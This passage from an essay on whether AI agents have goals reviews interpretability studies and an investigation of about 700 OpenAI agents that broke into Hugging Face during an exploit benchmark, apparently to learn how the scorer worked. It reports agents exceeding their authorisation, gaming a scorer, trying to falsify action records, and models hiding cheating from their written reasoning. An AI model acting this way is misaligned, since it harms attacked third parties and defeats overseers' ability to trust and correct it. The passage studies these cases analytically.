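An agent may also fail because it is mistaken about where things are. To look for such mistakes, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to predict what was in a cell from its coordinates and the network's activity just before it started to reason. In the 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe, which can only add up weighted signals, correctly identified the contents of about 39 per cent of the cells. A probe with a layer of 1,024 hidden units was correct for about 76 per cent. This second probe tended to mark several neighbouring cells as the goal, but its best single guess was on average less than two steps from the goal, even in the largest grids. It was worse at finding walls.

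The researchers treated the decoded map as the agent's beliefs and worked out which moves would have been best if the map were true:

| Cells a side | Moves that were best on the real grid (%) | Moves that were best on the decoded map (%) | Mistakes that were best moves on the decoded map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
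| 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |

The last column averages 58 per cent. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the agent's failures come from an imprecise internal map of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. That may be right, but the test is lenient. On open ground two of the four moves are often equally good, so even if the map misplaces the goal by a cell or two, some of the agent's mistakes will count as correct moves on that map by chance.

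In every row, the agent's moves fit the real grid better than the decoded map. We would expect the reverse if the agent used that map to choose its moves. The researchers reply that the decoded map is a single best guess, which leaves out the agent's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. However, each extra candidate also adds another way for a move to count as correct.

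A second kind of probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time using activity from before reasoning, and 66.5 per cent using activity from after reasoning, just before the agent gave its answer. For longer sequences, the earlier activity gave better predictions, with the first five moves all correct in 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing among four directions would get all five right about 0.1 per cent of the time. But if the goal were known to lie somewhere up and to the left, guessing between those two directions would get all five right about 3 per cent of the time, so part of the decoded plan may reflect only the general direction of the goal.

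Accuracy in reading the map also fell after reasoning, from 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the network gives up detail about its surroundings in favour of information about the next move. The lower accuracy does not necessarily mean that the information had gone, because the probe still got the next move wrong a third of the time, even though the model's choice of move is almost certain by that stage.

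As with the Sokoban network, altering an internal state gives better evidence that the system uses it than reading the state does. In a preliminary experiment, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the network's activity with its activity on a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The agent's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once, either at the symbols of the grid or immediately before the answer. Altering a single layer at the kind of position where the probes had read the map had no effect.

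Replacing everything at the grid symbols comes close to showing the model a different grid, so we learn little from it about any particular map inside the model. The model evidently contains information about where the goal is, but we still don't know whether the agent navigates using the map that the probes decoded.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

There is better evidence for a much smaller goal, ending a line with a rhyme. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second ending in "rabbit". Patterns of activity that stood for "rabbit" and "habit" were already present at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. This suggests that the model didn't wait until the end of the second line to find a rhyme, even though it produces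 text one piece at a time.

They then suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", and the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they also inserted a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", and the earlier words led up to it sensibly.

The rhyme word is an explicit goal, like the puzzle solver's subgoal "3 to B", because changing the state that represents it changes both the outcome and the steps towards it. But it lasts for only one line, so we can't infer from it that the model has goals that last through a conversation, let alone across conversations.

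In the same year, Samuel Marks and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied a longer-lasting tendency by training a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this, and three discovered what it had been trained to do. Some clues came from the model's internal activity and others from its training data. The exercise shows that investigators can discover a hidden aim. Their task was easier than it would be with an ordinary model, because someone knew the right answer and could tell the teams whether they had found it.

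### Why the agents broke into Hugging Face

In the most closely studied case of ascribing a motive to AI agents, nobody knew what the agents' actual motive was. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that required exploiting software flaws. About 700 of the agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigate for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

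The agents' circumstances support this judgement. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to complete in the required way. The agents had already found a way to work out the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not reached the answer in the required way. They had little reason to continue if they only wanted the answers, but they still needed to know how the scorer worked if they wanted to fool it.

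The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning. They looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had AI systems label the motives that each agent expressed. An agent could have several:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
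| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared resources or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI systems had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want the records of other attempts to see how the scorer had treated them. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

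A wish to pass the test does not explain everything they did, either. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt so that others could learn about the scorer. In their reasoning, they wrote about helping their "peers" or the "collective". This could be a kind of altruism, or they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions, since OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases, according to one researcher. Many also believed that they could no longer pass and so had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment abandoned its own version minutes before finishing, after reasoning that the risk to its task was too great.

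A devaluation test could separate some of these motives. Researchers could put agents in a simulation of the same situation, tell some of them exactly how the scorer works, and compare how often the two groups break in. If the informed agents broke in just as often as the others, curiosity about the scorer could not be the main reason. METR could not have tried this on the model responsible for about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

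### How far to trust written reasoning

The judgement therefore rests heavily on what the agents wrote. In one respect this is better evidence than the explanations people gave in the choice blindness experiments, which came after their choices. A model writes its reasoning before it acts and reads it as it continues, so the text is part of the computation that leads to the action.

The agents also had no obvious reason to disguise their reasoning. According to METR, many tried to find ways to falsify the record of their actions, but they showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer wouldn't look at it. Their reasoning often counted against them instead of excusing what they did. For example, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra".

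A model's stated reasoning can be part of its computation and still omit what changed its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to answer (A), and they supported their wrong answers with plausible arguments that did not mention the pattern. Similarly, some people who solved the two-cord puzzle after a hint did not mention the hint.

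In a similar experiment reported in 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so about 39 per cent of the time.

We can also alter the reasoning, as we would any other state, and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The model's answer depended heavily on the text in some tasks and very little in others. A model can answer many multiple-choice questions without writing anything down, but it could hardly carry out a long, complicated attack that way. The agents' reasoning about what to do next is therefore probably more reliable than the hint experiments suggest. Their stated motives are less certain, because a motive doesn't have to be worked out in steps.

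Training can make written reasoning less trustworthy. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, it learned to cheat without writing about it. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning, and suggests that this may be why the agents wrote so openly in their reasoning.

Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent or so of the agents. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They could not rule out that it sometimes misled them, and they had no time to check its labels carefully. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained faked records of actions, although all the cases they found were small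 and obvious tests.

These weaknesses affect the numbers in the table more than the conclusion. The agents' situation, messages and reasoning all suggest that they were looking for information about the scorer. There is much less evidence about why a good score mattered to them, because METR didn't investigate how their training produced this behaviour.

### Whose goals they are

In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, including Mario Giulianelli, who led the grid study, warned against reading too much into cases like this. They compared research on AI "scheming", in which a system secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, which relied on striking anecdotes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and made the signs for "water" and "bird", people took this for a new compound word, although she may have been naming the water and then the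 bird. Summerfield and colleagues thought that research on scheming also relied too much on anecdotes, lacked a clear theory and was too quick to describe AI systems in human terms.

This criticism applies less to METR's investigation than it would to a few alarming quotations, because METR counted motives across many agents and considered a rival explanation. But the investigation had no control group. We would learn more by comparing agents that differed only in whether their tasks were possible.

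Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we should think of a chatbot as playing a role. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I'm thinking of an object" has usually chosen one, but a language model may not have. If we regenerate its final answer several times, it may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies. On this view, the model is playing the character of someone who has chosen an object. Similarly, if a chatbot says it wants to avoid being switched off, the wish belongs to the character it is playing, as Hamlet's wish for revenge belongs to Hamlet and not to the actor.

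One reply is that a model that breaks in while playing a role has still broken in. Shanahan and colleagues accept this, and say that a system playing a character with an instinct for survival could be as dangerous as a person with that instinct. An actor also has goals of his own, such as giving a good performance, so comparing the model to an actor doesn't help much in deciding whether the model has goals of its own.

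The view suggests a test. If a goal belongs to a character, it should disappear when a new prompt gives the model a different character to play. If GPT-OSS-20B were drawn to useless keys whether it was playing a careful engineer or a bored tourist, we would naturally ascribe the attraction to the model.

Interpretivists have less trouble with characters. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman took this approach in a 2025 paper on what ChatGPT wants. On this approach, if one set of desires best predicts ChatGPT's behaviour across many conversations, it has those desires, even if it acquired them by learning to play a helpful assistant. If each prompt requires a new set, it has no lasting desires. However, two different sets may predict its behaviour equally well, a difficulty Dennett accepted in the case of the woman called Ella.

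David Chalmers hopes to settle such questions with propositional interpretability, a programme he proposed in 2025 that aims to describe an AI system's internal workings as attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Ideally, researchers would have a running log of everything the system believes and wants. The grid study is an early attempt at a few entries in such a log, and much work remains. Its probes could roughly locate the goal square in the network's representation, but representing a square does not show that the system wants to reach it.

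In the meantime, Chalmers suggests speaking of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-desires something if we can interpret its behaviour as showing a desire for it, whether or not the system has a mind. This is useful because we can say that the agents quasi-wanted to understand the scorer without first agreeing on what wanting is, but it leaves open whether anything in the computation corresponds to the goal.

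*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) defends a more realist view. Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour can be successfully predicted from the intentional stance, whereas List treats such success as evidence that a system is intentional. We believe in gravity because it explains how things move. Similarly, List argues, if we can explain a system well only by treating it as an agent, we have reason to believe that it really is one. He compares this to a driving licence, which is evidence that someone can drive but does not constitute the ability.

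List considers the objection that language models merely produce statistically likely text and give inconsistent answers to different people. Drawing on work by Levinstein and Herrmann, he replies that an accurate picture of the world helps in predicting text, so training may produce states that work as beliefs even though nobody set out to create them. Whether it has done so is largely an empirical question. List answers the objection that an AI system is really just an algorithm by arguing that a person is also a collection of cells, and that a correct description at one level doesn't make a description at another level false.

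That reply is sound, but a higher-level description can also be false, as it was for the blue-minimising robot. Under a stricter test in List's own account, a system controls its actions only if its goal states make a difference to them. This means that without the goal it would not have acted as it did, and with the goal it would have acted the same way in other similar circumstances. The rhyme experiment comes close to showing this for one word. Nobody has changed the supposed goal of the agents at Hugging Face and observed what they then do.

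### What depends on the answer

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the block-tower experiments, has pointed out a gap in arguments that AI systems are dangerous because they are agents. If being an agent means only that the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour well, our evidence for agency comes from the situations we have observed, none of which involved a catastrophe. We need a further reason to expect the stance to keep predicting well in situations unlike these. Shah would look for that reason in the system's mechanism, in trends across many systems, or in the kinds of solution that training tends to find.

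It is reasonable to reject goal ascriptions that fail in new situations, but we would often discover the failure too late. If we know only that an agent has reached the goal square in thousands of grids, we can't predict that it will go out of its way for a key. We have some basis for predicting what it will do the first time it sees a key if we have altered one of its internal states and got the results we expected.

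A second consequence concerns responsibility. List argues that a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from and controls its actions through states such as beliefs and goals. Courts rely on roughly these conditions when they treat a planned crime differently from harm done by a sleepwalker. List does not claim that any present system meets the conditions, but he does not think deterministic software rules them out. His reasons are that many philosophers hold that free will is compatible with determinism, and that we explain what an agent does by assuming it could have chosen otherwise.

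The agents at Hugging Face fit parts of this description well. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and at least one declined to take part for that reason. But free will is usually regarded as necessary for moral responsibility, not sufficient. It is unclear what it would mean to hold an agent accountable after its run has ended and its developer has locked the model away. Even if the agents shared the blame, OpenAI would be no less at fault, just as a company that fails to supervise its staff is still at fault when an employee knowingly breaks the rules.

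The third consequence concerns moral status, meaning whether a system's interests matter for its own sake. Many philosophers think moral status requires the capacity to feel, and the experiments on goals provide little evidence about that. Others think agency may be enough. In their 2024 report *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues treated consciousness and a sufficiently rich form of agency as two possible grounds for moral status. Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini have argued that some language agents already have wellbeing, because they have beliefs and desires, and on several leading theories, satisfying an agent's desires makes its life go better.

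This argument covers far too much if any goal counts, since a thermostat would then have an interest in a warm room. Those who base moral status on agency require more than a target value, such as the ability to reflect on one's aims and revise them. They also need to know who has those aims. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages during the tests at OpenAI, nearly all running on the same model. Almost all of those agents shared one set of interests if desires belong to the model, but if desires belong to the characters, there may have been more than a thousand sets, most of which ended within a few days.
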